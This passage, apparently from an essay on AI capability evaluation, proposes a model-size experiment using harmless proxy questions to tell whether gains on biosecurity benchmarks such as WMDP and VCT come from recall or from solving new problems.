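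The two thresholds roughly match the distinction between recall and learned structure. A model might reach the first mainly by recalling and organizing published knowledge, but reaching the second probably requires solving new problems. A smooth trend across model sizes on WMDP or VCT does little to resolve Mowshowitz's doubt, because the trend could come entirely from recall while the ability to solve new problems appeared suddenly.

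### A size test that could work

A developer could get more from a size trend by controlling what goes into it. Most of the following design needs no hazardous questions.

1. Train one family of models on fixed data. Five or more sizes, spread over at least a hundredfold range, would show the shape of the curve. Each size needs its own tuning, and all of them need the same later training. Repeating the smaller runs would show how much depends on chance.
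2. Write harmless questions that match the hazardous ones in format, difficulty and number of steps. Questions about failed experiments on garden plants, for example, could stand in for questions about dangerous organisms. Models have little reason to refuse them, and outside researchers can check them.
3. Sort the factual questions by how many training documents state the particular answer, not by how many mention the subject. Include some arbitrary facts that no document states, as a control.
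4. Add problems written after the training data ended. Their answers should follow from older knowledge, because a question about an unpredictable new fact would test only whether the model had seen it. New results from harmless experiments would be suitable if an expert could have predicted them.
5. Give partial credit, record refusals separately and fix the amount of reasoning. Then repeat the test with a larger reasoning allowance.

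Each set also needs enough questions. At around 50% accuracy, about 770 questions give a 95% margin of error of 5 points on the difference between two models, if their errors are independent. With VCT's 107 text questions, the margin is 13 points.

| Result as models grow | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Common facts improve first and rarer ones later, while new problems stay near chance | Mostly recall |
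| New problems improve as well | Some learned structure in this subject |
| Facts that no document states improve | Better guessing, or text that the search missed |
| Scores stay flat and refusals are frequent | None, until the test separates refusals from ignorance |

Training a whole family of models, up to the size of the leading ones, would be very expensive. A developer could use its main model as the largest and train only the smaller ones for this purpose, provided that all of them see the same data in the same proportions. Stopping at small sizes would also save money, but the evaluator would again have to predict a large model's performance from that of small ones.

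The results on harmless questions are useful only if performance on hazardous questions follows the same trend. A small, vetted team could check this by giving the same models a private set of hazardous questions and comparing the curves. Li and colleagues did something similar with 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, scored about the same on these as on the public WMDP questions, both before and after a procedure meant to remove the knowledge. Two models are too few to establish that the public questions are a reliable substitute, and questions about garden plants are further from the hazardous subject than WMDP's are. The team would therefore need to repeat the check at every model size.
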